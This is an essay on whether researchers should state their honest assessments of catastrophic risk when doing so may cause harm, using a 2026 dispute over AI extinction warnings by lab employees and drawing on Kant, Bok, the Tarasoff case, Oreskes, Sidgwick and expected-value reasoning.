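# Should researchers state their honest assessments of catastrophic risk even when doing so may cause harm?

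## What the question asks

Researchers sometimes believe that a catastrophe is possible but expect that saying so will cause harm. A seismologist may fear that a warning will empty a city for an earthquake that never comes, and an epidemiologist may fear that one will send people rushing to hospitals. Whether they should speak anyway is an ethical question that arises in any field where experts' worst expectations are both frightening and uncertain. In September 2026, it became the subject of a public dispute about artificial intelligence.

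### The September 2026 statements

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human). In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear.

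Evan Hubinger, who had not resigned, replied within two hours. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people want. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models remained low.

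Others then gave their own views. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI agreed only in part. He did not know what probability he gave to literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quoted Anthropic's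 chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

These replies are good evidence of what some people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. The people who answered Coxon also chose to answer, so they cannot be assumed to represent their colleagues. Nolan cites a wider but older survey of machine learning researchers, conducted by the group AI Impacts in 2022. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

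Coxon's charge that senior people soften their views in public is harder to settle, because outsiders cannot hear their private conversations. The public record is mixed. Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, have both been frank in public. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed both figures. Yet the employees who backed Coxon wrote as if they had long held something back, and Zeteo's writers asked them "what took you all so long?"

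Coxon's posts passed 150 million views within days, whereas Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that a claim can spread because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over those who warned before him.

Objections also came quickly, on quite different grounds. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to fall into a "doom loop" of talk about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, which he thought fed a general fear of change. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms Coxon described. Michael was hardly neutral, though. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects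 Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its models, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejected the claim and objected to people making it. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were being "incredibly destructive for everybody" when they said it could, because they terrified the public. Amodei had responded to a similar complaint in August, saying that warnings were not the main cause of the public's hostility to AI, which he attributed to "a crisis of trust" (Fortune, 2026).

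In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, accepted Coxon's testimony about what people at the companies think but denied that their technical skill qualifies them to forecast human extinction. He argued that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, since every alarm brings in more investment. The science writer Philip Ball also disputed the insiders' authority. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he objected more to the framing than to the number, because the industry had set the terms of the debate and journalists assumed that those who make a technology must know best what it will do. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the AI incidents so far had generally been security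 incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

Two journalists objected to the effect of such warnings on the public. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Forlini (2026), writing two days after the resignation, complained that posts like Coxon's leave people anxious and "unsure what to do next".

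Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon's circumstances don't fit the marketing explanation well. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

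Much of this disagreement is about whether the risk is real. If LeCun is right about that, Hubinger has made an honest mistake, and the natural remedy is to show him where he went wrong. The ethical question comes from the other part of LeCun's complaint, that saying such things does damage. It is hardest when a researcher has thought carefully, has decent reasons for the belief, and can foresee the damage.

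### Four ways of not being frank

Coxon accused his senior colleagues of softening what they said, which is different from lying. People's positions on this question depend on distinguishing between several such acts.

A researcher's *honest assessment* is the probability or judgement they would give if nothing depended on how others received it. *Lying* is asserting what one believes to be false so that others will believe it. *Misleading* is causing a false belief through true statements or selective emphasis. *Withholding* is not stating a belief, whether or not anyone has asked, and *failing to volunteer* is withholding when nobody has asked. *Candour* is the opposite of failing to volunteer: offering one's honest assessment unprompted. A researcher who never lies may still not be candid.

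Suppose a researcher has a credence of 5% that work in her field will lead to human extinction within thirty years (a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability). A journalist asks how likely she thinks that is. If she says there is no chance of it, she lies. If she says that no existing system could do such a thing and that hundreds of talented people are working on safety, both statements may be true, but she misleads him if he concludes, as she intended, that she isn't worried. If she says that she doesn't discuss her personal estimates, she withholds hers, but he knows it and can draw his own conclusions or ask someone else. Even in an interview, she can fail to volunteer her view if the question is too narrow. For example, if he asks whether the model her company released last week is safe to use at home, she can truthfully say yes without mentioning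 what she expects of its successors.

Even if no journalist asks, the researcher can still lie by publishing an opinion piece that calls the fear of extinction baseless. She can mislead by giving a public lecture on the dangers of her field that covers only fraud, bias and lost jobs, so that the audience takes the list to be complete. She can withhold her estimate by deleting it from a draft report. She can also fail to volunteer it by publishing technical papers and never raising the subject. Under the definitions above, the last two count as the same act when nobody has asked, although deleting the estimate takes a decision and never raising the subject may not.

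A rule against lying therefore settles very little, because it forbids only the flat denial and the opinion piece. Silence can also mislead. People expect a dam inspector to report cracks, so they take his silence to mean that the dam is sound. A researcher whose job is to look for danger is in a similar position.

By the same distinctions, Coxon's phrase about couching could describe either misleading or honest statements. An executive who privately thinks the odds of disaster are one in four, but tells reporters only that there are "challenges to manage", is probably misleading them. Another who hedges because she is unsure is giving her honest assessment. A researcher who tries to be frank may also leave a false impression. Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.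 People also dispute what such probabilities mean.

### Assessments and dangerous details

Some true statements are dangerous because of what a listener can do with them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term, *information hazard*, which *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Calling something an information hazard does not imply that it should be withheld. Bostrom catalogued such harms and expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of information.

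His definition also leaves out harm from false information. If the danger of extinction by AI is imaginary, "AI will kill us all" is a harmful falsehood and not an information hazard. But "I think extinction by AI is 5% likely" reports the speaker's belief, so it is true if she holds that belief. It can therefore be an information hazard even if the danger is imaginary.

Bostrom distinguishes a *data hazard*, where the risk comes from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is enough. His example of an idea hazard is using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Merely drawing attention to a known danger can also help someone who wants to exploit it. Other hazards he lists don't require a malicious listener. A vivid description can trigger states of mind that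 a dry one would not, so "kill us all" and "a 5% chance of extinction" may affect the same reader differently. A subject that attracts cranks can also damage the reputation of any serious person who takes it up, so the most capable researchers stay away.

The question concerns assessments of risk, not the technical details that could help someone cause a catastrophe. A virologist gives an assessment when she puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 5%, but she gives out dangerous details if she publishes the pathogen's sequence and the steps for assembling it. The case for withholding such details is strong, but it applies poorly to assessments, because a probability doesn't help anyone build a pathogen. Similarly, Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone included no method for making it do so.

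Stating a risk estimate is harder to separate from sharing dangerous information once people ask for reasons. To explain why she says 5% and not 1%, the virologist may have to point to a particular weakness, and at some stage her explanation becomes an idea hazard. She can usually stop before that point and say openly that she is withholding the details, which misleads nobody.

### Why small probabilities make it hard

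Suppose a researcher gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the events she calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time. The odds are nineteen to one that the catastrophe will not happen, and if it doesn't, she will look like an alarmist. She will not have been wrong, but a single non-event cannot show that, and there are no past human extinctions to check her calibration against.

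The stakes, however, favor speaking. A 5 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, several times the number killed in both world wars combined. If the researcher is right to worry and a warning could have helped, her silence was a terrible mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to the consequences of speaking. A frank statement that lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, from 5% to 4.9%, saves eight million lives in expectation, and one that raises it by the same amount, perhaps by spurring a rival to hurry, loses eight million. No one can measure a change that small, so an argument from consequences can give an enormous reason to speak or to keep quiet, depending on a guess about whether the statement would raise or lower the probability.

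A statement's *side effects* are all its consequences other than listeners being better informed, and people have predicted many bad ones. Listeners may become frightened or depressed, or conclude that nothing they do matters. A few may turn violent. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products after threats against AI companies and an attempted firebombing of Altman's house. If no disaster comes, the speaker and her whole field may lose credibility. Companies and governments may hear only that the technology is powerful and rush to get it first. Someone malicious may learn where to look for ways to cause harm. The public may neglect harms already under way, or turn against a useful medicine or machine. Legislators may pass bad laws in a hurry. The speaker may lose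 her job, and with it any influence she had over the danger.

People who take these predictions seriously still disagree about what the researcher should do. Some think she owes the public her honest assessment even if people may react badly to it. Others think the predicted harm can outweigh the value of candour, so she may sometimes keep quiet and occasionally must. Others judge science by whether the research community as a whole finds the truth and communicates it, rather than by the honesty of individuals. Still others think she must not lie, or on stricter versions of the view mislead, but may choose which truths to tell, when, and to whom.

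## The case for a duty to say what one believes

When Coxon's colleagues confirmed that they shared his fears, Zeteo's writers wanted to know why they had taken so long. The question assumes that they had a duty to speak. An argument for that duty runs as follows:

1. People have a right to know about serious risks that others impose on them.
2. A researcher who studies such a risk knows things about it that they don't.
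3. Telling them would cost her no more than she can reasonably bear.
4. So she must tell them.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because even if people have a right to know, the duty to tell them might fall on the researcher's employer or a government agency. The argument needs a further premise, that whoever has the knowledge must share it if nobody better placed will. That premise is the hardest to defend, but the others also need careful defense.

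An astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth did not create the danger, but should speak up for the same reason that anyone should shout at a person about to step in front of a bus. A laboratory that builds something dangerous exposes people to a risk they have not accepted, so they have a complaint against it even if the accident never happens. A surgeon needs a patient's consent before an operation with a 1% chance of killing him, and it would be strange if people who imposed a 5% risk of death on everyone did not have to mention it. This argument supports a right to know about risks, which is much weaker than a right to veto them. No society could function if each person could veto each risk, and nobody asks a whole town for consent before opening a road.

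A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% is uncertain whether it will happen, but she knows the evidence and what she makes of it, and she often knows that her colleagues are worried too. Much of the news in Coxon's posts was that the people building AI were afraid of it. That matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a company's reassurances, even if Marcus is right that building AI does not qualify a person to forecast extinction.

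The premise about losses covers only the researcher's own. It leaves out harm to others, such as an engineer attacked by a stranger because of her warning. Defenders of the duty must therefore show either that such harms are too rare or too unpredictable to count for much, or that they do not release her from the duty. Immanuel Kant held about the most extreme version of the second position.

### Lying to the murderer

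In 1797 the political writer Benjamin Constant accused "a German philosopher" of holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is chasing, is hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant acknowledged the view as his and defended it the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*.

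Kant argued that truth is not a possession we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He thought that if you lie to a murderer about where your friend is, you do the murderer no wrong, but you wrong humanity in general, because you do what you can to make people's declarations worthless, and all contracts depend on declarations. He also held liars, but not honest people, responsible for the consequences of what they say. Suppose you say that your friend is not in the house, and he has in fact slipped out unseen. The murderer then meets him in the street and kills him. Kant held you responsible for that death. If you had truthfully said that your friend was inside, and the murderer had found him there, Kant would have called the harm an accident.

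Few philosophers accept Kant's position. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, concluded that it "cannot be salvaged". One lie to a murderer plainly does not stop people from making contracts, and Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, called the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate".

Wood (2011) read Kant more sympathetically in *Kant and the right to lie*. He argued that Kant used "declaration" to mean a statement that others have a right to rely on, such as sworn testimony or a term in a contract. Wood doubted that a murderer could ever demand one, and thought that Kant's real concern was with politicians who lie to the public. He imagined a witness who swears to tell the truth unless a lie would lead to a more just outcome. No jury should trust such a witness. On this reading, Kant's rule fits researchers much better than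 the householder. A researcher who testifies to a legislature or signs a safety report is making a declaration, and if she would lie whenever the truth seemed dangerous, nobody could rely on her statements about risk.

The philosopher Sissela Bok offered a less rigid test in her book *Lying* (1978). She thought some lies are acceptable, but that the liar has to justify them. He must first look for an honest alternative. If there is none, he must ask whether reasonable people, including those he means to deceive, would accept his reasons if he stated them openly. The lie to the murderer passes this test easily. A researcher who denies a risk of extinction to keep people calm does badly on it, because the people she deceives are among those who may die, and she nearly always has an honest alternative, such as declining to comment. She would also have to openly defend a policy of telling people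 they are safe whenever she thinks they would take the truth badly, and her reassurances would be useless to anyone who knew of that policy.

But neither Kant nor Bok gives the researcher a reason to volunteer anything. Kant's duty of truthfulness binds a person only "if he must speak at all". Timmermann explains that the murderer forces the householder to answer yes or no by threatening to kill him too. If silence were possible, it would be harmless. According to *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), a study of Kant's letters and other ethical writings, Kant distinguished lying from reticence, and allowing someone to remain ignorant may be permissible. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, reported a common view that we have an absolute duty only to make what we affirm true, while full candour is an ideal that the real world often keeps us from reaching. Bok wrote that every lie needs a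 justification but not every secret does.

In *Secrets vs. Lies* (2018), Mahon argued against Bok that withholding information also needs a justification when the speaker believes it is relevant to the conversation. His example is a friend who asks how to spend a free afternoon in New York. If I know of a new gallery he would like and don't mention it, I treat him as less deserving of the information than I would consider myself in his place. By the same reasoning, a researcher needs a justification for withholding what she believes about the dangers of her field when a journalist asks about them or when she lectures on them, though she will often have a good enough one.

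Mahon's argument does not cover a researcher who writes technical papers and is never asked about catastrophic risk. He thought it unclear whether someone who overhears strangers planning their afternoon does anything wrong by not interrupting to mention a gallery. Most people would think it wrong to stay silent if the strangers were about to walk into a burning building.

### The duty to warn

The best-known legal case about such a duty began in Berkeley in 1969. According to the complaint that Tatiana Tarasoff's parents later filed, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana, when she came home from Brazil. At the psychologist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered the staff to take no further steps to confine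 him. Nobody warned Tatiana, and Poddar killed her two months after confiding his plan.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tatiana Tarasoff's parents to sue the therapists of the man who killed her. It ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim. Psychiatrists had objected that their forecasts of violence were wrong more often than right. The judges replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved. They also said that confidentiality "ends where the public peril begins".

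Both replies help the researcher who wants to speak, because she does not have to be sure of the danger and a promise of secrecy to her employer does not settle the matter. But the judges also restated the ordinary rule that nobody has to warn the target of someone else's threat without a special relationship to either the target or the person making the threat. The therapists had such a relationship with Poddar. The police also knew of the threat, but they owed Tatiana no warning because they had no such relationship. By this standard, a researcher inside a company that is building something dangerous has a stronger duty than a professor who has only studied it, even though the professor can usually speak more freely.

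The therapist's duty was to protect the victim, and warning her was only one way to do that. The Supreme Court of California said that telling the police might be enough in some cases, and that a therapist should reveal confidences discreetly and only where necessary. A researcher could argue that she has done her duty once she has told a regulator with the power to act. If no such regulator exists, or the one she told has done nothing, she has a stronger reason to tell the public.

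About two-thirds of American states adopted some version of the duty. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) based it on the victim's moral right to avoid a preventable death and on the therapist's ability to prevent it. The paper reported that most states require an identifiable victim and an imminent threat. A chance of human extinction within thirty years may not count as imminent, and the victims would be everyone. Tatiana could also have stayed away from Poddar if she had known of the danger, but a person who learns that the whole species is in danger has nowhere to go. The warning can help him only if enough other people hear it and act together.

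William Clark, one of the dissenting judges, predicted that the ruling would increase violence because patients would avoid treatment or stop confiding in their therapists. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested a version of that prediction by comparing homicide rates in states that adopted different laws at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised the rate by 5%. States do not adopt such laws at random, so other differences between states may explain part of the result, and homicide rates are not direct evidence that patients stopped confiding. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a rule that seems obviously correct in Tatiana's case may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Similarly, if a company expects its researchers to announce every danger they find, it may stop asking them to look for dangers.

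### Scientists as sentinels

Scientists, unlike therapists, do not have patients who threaten people, but the historian of science Naomi Oreskes has argued that they still have a duty to warn. Her main example is the chemist Sherwood Rowland. In the 1970s he and Mario Molina found that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Rowland warned politicians and the public and pressed for controls on the gases.

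*What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?* (Oreskes, 2020) recounts that the chemical industry attacked Sherwood Rowland and that some colleagues wanted to exclude him from scientific assessments of ozone. They thought his activism undermined the objectivity of the process, or would seem to, although the panels sometimes included scientists from industry. Rowland asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if scientists would only "stand around and wait for them to come true". In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to control ozone-depleting gases.

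Oreskes imagines what would have happened if Rowland and his colleagues had published only in journals. Fifty years later, doctors notice a surge in cataracts and skin cancer, and farmers see their crops failing. A commission finds the old papers, but too late to repair the damage. She concludes that scientists must act as sentinels for threats that ordinary people have no other way of knowing about. Rosenblum (2020) makes the related point that most people can choose not to think about climate change, but those who study it for a living cannot.

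Someone else might have read Rowland's papers and raised the alarm, so the story exaggerates how much depended on him. He is also a favorable example because he was right. A fair test of the duty would have to include scientists who sincerely warned of disasters that never came. But Rowland would have been reckless to assume that somebody else would speak, when some of the people who understood the problem best thought he was already saying too much.

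Oreskes also suggests that scientists have clients, as doctors and lawyers do, and this relationship could support the duty. In her view, the public is a client because it pays for much of their research, and scientists who justify their work by its value to humanity have all of humanity as clients. The same applies to private companies that justify their work this way.

A scientist's duty to speak covers the dangers she understands, but she should be restrained about remedies she doesn't. Rowland could say which gases were destroying the ozone layer, but a climate modeller has no special knowledge of carbon pricing. Similarly, a researcher can state her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe without telling legislators which law to pass.

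Oreskes received hate mail and threatening calls after she wrote about the scientific consensus on climate change, and people tried to get her fired. Yet the scientists she and her colleagues interviewed mostly feared the disapproval of other scientists. Several cited James Hansen, who testified to Congress about global warming in 1988, as a warning against speaking out, but Hansen went on to win many prizes and considerable public admiration. For established scientists, then, the consequences of speaking out are often milder than they expect. They may be much worse for a junior researcher whose employer would dismiss her, and Oreskes acknowledges that her university's support helped her.

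### Letting citizens choose the risk

Two people can agree that a technology has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of curing most diseases, and still disagree about whether to build it. Knowing how the technology works does not entitle either of them to decide for everyone else. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to make such choices, usually through their representatives, and they cannot do so if the people who know the odds withhold them. A researcher who releases only the estimates she expects the public to handle well is making part of that decision for them.

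Experts who hide their doubts often have good intentions. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, quotes the economist Dani Rodrik as saying that economists disagree in their seminars about the effects of trade agreements but hide their doubts in public, so as not to provide "ammunition to the barbarians", meaning people who do not understand the gains from trade. A voter who heard only the public version would think economists were more certain than they were, and would judge the agreements accordingly.

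One objection is that most people cannot interpret what experts tell them. The philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have a basic duty of honesty to the public. In response, Moore argued that people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on representatives, journalists and campaign groups who have looked into the matter more closely. During the AIDS epidemic, for instance, activists learned enough about clinical trials to dispute how researchers ran them, and many other people trusted the activists to do so on their behalf. A researcher's estimate can therefore be useful even if most people would misread it, provided that competent intermediaries explain it. Moore's answer is much weaker when the intermediaries are incompetent or partisan.

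This argument, unlike the rule against lying, gives researchers a reason to volunteer their views, since nobody can ask about a danger they have never heard of. It also applies to reassuring views. If citizens need to know what researchers think, LeCun has as much reason to say he is not worried as Hubinger has to say he is worried.

But citizens do not need to hear from every researcher to learn what researchers believe. The public could learn more from a good anonymous survey than from a hundred separate posts, and anonymity would spare researchers most of the personal harm that speaking publicly can bring. Each researcher should therefore answer such surveys honestly and not help to hide what her colleagues think, but she has a duty to speak for herself only when the public would otherwise not find out. The duty to warn makes this more pressing if she works on the source of the danger.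 If every researcher assumes that others will speak, nobody will, so she cannot simply assume it.

### What doctors told cancer patients

Doctors faced a smaller version of this question for centuries. MacIntyre (1994) quotes Samuel Johnson, who would have allowed a lie to a murderer but not to a sick man "for fear of alarming him". Johnson added that nobody can be sure what effect the news will have. Most doctors in the mid-twentieth century disagreed with him. In a survey Donald Oken published in 1961, about 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. According to Moore, they feared that patients might kill themselves, and some felt that treatment was futile anyway. Moore calls the fear of suicide unsubstantiated and takes the survey as a reminder that experts often distrust the public as much as the public distrusts them.

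Within two decades the profession had reversed itself. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that 97% of doctors given the same questionnaire at a university hospital preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. Treatment had improved by then, and courts had begun to require informed consent. In both surveys doctors gave clinical experience as their main reason, although it had led them to opposite policies, and no decisive study had changed their minds. Doctors who never told their patients had no way of learning how patients would take the news. Researchers who have always kept quiet in public are in much the same position when they predict the effects of candour.

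The feared harm was real but rare. Using the records of more than six million Swedes, Fang Fang and colleagues (2012) found that people in the first week after a cancer diagnosis killed themselves at about twelve times the rate of people without cancer. Over the first year the rate was about three times as high, which meant roughly six suicides for every 10,000 patients. The study could not fully separate the effect of the news from that of the illness, but the peak in the first week suggests that the news contributed. Doctors today generally respond to that danger by supporting patients after telling them, and few would go back to hiding diagnoses from all patients to protect the small number at risk.

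Warning the public about catastrophic risk differs from telling a patient his diagnosis in several ways. A patient usually depends on one doctor, and may never learn the diagnosis if that doctor hides it. The public can listen to thousands of researchers, many of whom disagree, so one researcher's silence deprives people of less. Her alarm may also mislead them more, because no test can confirm a 5% chance of extinction the way a biopsy can confirm cancer. And a doctor can usually offer some treatment along with the bad news.

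A patient can also decline to hear his diagnosis, and the doctor can ask how much he wants to know. A researcher who posts her estimate online reaches people who would have declined, some of them already desperate, and she is not in the room when they read it. This gives her a reason for care that the doctor lacks. It is a weaker reason for silence, because a patient who refuses to hear his diagnosis is deciding mainly about his own life, while a citizen who would rather not hear about a danger to everyone cannot refuse on behalf of neighbours who want to act on it.

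## The case that predicted harm can outweigh candour

Suppose an epidemiologist gives a new virus a 5% chance of causing a pandemic. She expects that if she says so tonight, thousands of frightened people will crowd into hospitals, where some of them will catch it. In two days the hospitals will have separate entrances for people with symptoms. Most of us would tell her to wait. Consequentialists can explain why, because they hold that any act, including making a statement, is right if no alternative would have better results. On this view, the truth of her warning doesn't by itself justify the infections it would cause.

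Consequentialists judge silence by its effects too, so by their standard a researcher who could prevent a disaster by speaking, and doesn't, has done wrong. They set no fixed limit on what she should sacrifice, so they may even ask more of her than defenders of a duty to warn do. But most consequentialists deny that honesty matters apart from its effects on people.

### Sidgwick on secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that lies usually do harm by misleading the people who hear them and by weakening the confidence people need in one another's word. Where neither harm matters, he thought a lie could be right. His example in *The Methods of Ethics* is a voter who gives a false answer when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. The questioner has no business knowing, and if people stop believing what others say about their votes, the ballot becomes more secret.

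A false reassurance about a catastrophe does both kinds of harm. The people who hear it need the truth, and if the public stops believing what researchers say about safety, even their true statements become useless. But Sidgwick allowed another exception that looks more promising for a researcher who wants to conceal her views. Breaking a useful rule may do good if only a few people break it, just as a single traveller can cross a bridge that a marching army might break. Those few may have to hide what they do so that others don't copy them. Sidgwick concluded that it could be right to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He even thought this doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric", meaning that only a few people should know it.

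Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism* (also published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013) defends Sidgwick with a series of cases. In one, a general learns that a soldier with two small children has deserted, a crime that carries life imprisonment. Only one or two trusted officers know. If the army heard that fathers could desert and go free, it would fight much less well, so the general cannot pardon him openly. But he can destroy the file, send the man to work behind the lines and order those who know to forget the matter.

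Another of their cases is closer to the researcher's. Suppose well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but saying so would put most of them off giving at all, and asking for 10% would raise more money. A philosopher should then recommend 10% in public, give more herself, and tell the full truth to a friend who could live up to it. In an interview reprinted in the economist Bryan Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer told the podcaster Joe Walker that he would admit this reasoning to anyone who thought the matter through and challenged him. A researcher could similarly tell the public that the danger is serious enough to regulate, and give her estimate of extinction only to officials, colleagues and people who press her for it.

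The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 10% figure is advice, and people who follow it are doing what the philosopher hoped they would. A risk estimate is evidence that people use to make their own decisions, including whether the researcher's company should be allowed to carry on. If she softens it, they may decide differently than they would have if she had told the truth.

### Honesty up to a threshold

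Someone can believe in a duty of honesty that does not depend on good results and still think that enough harm overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this view threshold deontology. A duty holds despite bad consequences until they pass a threshold, after which the consequences determine what is right. For example, a person might be forbidden to torture an innocent man to save two others but permitted to do it to save a thousand. Some versions set the same threshold for every duty, while others set a higher one for graver wrongs. For most people, a friend's life is well past the threshold for lying to a murderer, which is why Kant's answer that the lie is still wrong seems so strange.

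Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred, but catastrophic risk raises a worse problem. If expected deaths count, a one-in-a-million change in the chance of human extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, well above a threshold of a thousand. The duty of honesty would then rarely bind the people who study such risks, whose honesty the public most needs. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by counting only harms that the speaker has strong evidence for, like the harm the householder expects when the murderer is standing in front of him. A remote chance that an interview will contribute to human extinction would not release a researcher from the duty to tell the truth in it.

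A threshold can also limit the freedom to keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is just as plausible that personal prerogatives give way when using them would have awful results. An astronomer is normally free to spend the evening with her family instead of appearing on television, but not if she alone has just spotted an asteroid heading for Earth.

### The comparison as a formula

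The consequentialist's comparison is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the researcher keeps quiet and *q* the chance if she speaks. Let *N* be the number of lives at stake, and *S* the expected cost of the statement's other side effects, converted into lives as best she can. She should speak if

(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *S*

The left side is the number of lives she expects to save by changing the chance of catastrophe. It accounts for anything that raises that chance, such as a rival hurrying to get the technology first. *S* covers the other harms, including distress, violence and lost trust.

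Suppose a danger could kill all 8 billion people alive, and one interview would lower the chance of that by one in a million. The interview would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Suppose the researcher also thinks the interview has a 1% chance of provoking an attack that kills one person, and that the distress it causes would be as bad as ten deaths. *S* is then 10.01, so she should clearly speak. She should speak even if the interview would lower the chance by only two in a billion.

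But if the interview would raise the chance by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths, and the frightened readers and the possible attack would barely add to the total. Since nobody can measure so small a change, she has to guess its direction. If she thinks the interview is 51% likely to lower the risk by one in a million and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount, the expected gain is 160 lives. Swapping the two percentages gives an expected loss of 160 lives, and she has no way of telling a 51% hunch from a 49% one.

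This is a problem for people who want her to keep quiet, because the harms they point to are usually ones they can foresee, such as panic or an attack on an engineer, and in the formula even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs them. It is equally a problem for people who think the stakes are so high that she must speak, since the stakes are just as high if speaking makes things worse. Guesses about whether speaking raises or lowers the risk also tend to follow people's interests. An employee whose company would prefer quiet will find it easy to believe that talk of extinction speeds up the race, while a researcher who enjoys attention will readily believe that publicity saves lives.

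A researcher can assume that the unforeseen good and bad effects of a frank warning cancel out, and weigh only the harms she can foresee, only if she has no reason to expect more of one than the other. She usually has some reason. People who know about a danger are generally better at avoiding it, which suggests that accurate warnings help on average. But a warning that a technology is powerful enough to kill everyone may also make some people want it. She cannot settle the matter for a single interview, but she has a better chance of learning how frank warnings tend to turn out, which would help her choose a policy for all her interviews.

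### Rules, trust and integrity

Many consequentialists think a researcher should not do this calculation every time she speaks. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend secrecy, but they doubt that trying to maximise the good is always the best way to make decisions. People miscalculate, and once they feel free to break a rule for the general good, they are likely to break it for their own benefit too. Both are good reasons for the researcher to be honest by habit.

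A researcher's reputation for honesty also remains useful for decades after any one interview. If she hides her estimate this year to avoid a panic and the public finds out, people may not believe her next year when she says that an experiment must stop. They may also stop believing colleagues who never hid anything. How much trust people lose in such cases is an empirical question, but she is likely to underestimate the loss because it comes later and falls largely on others.

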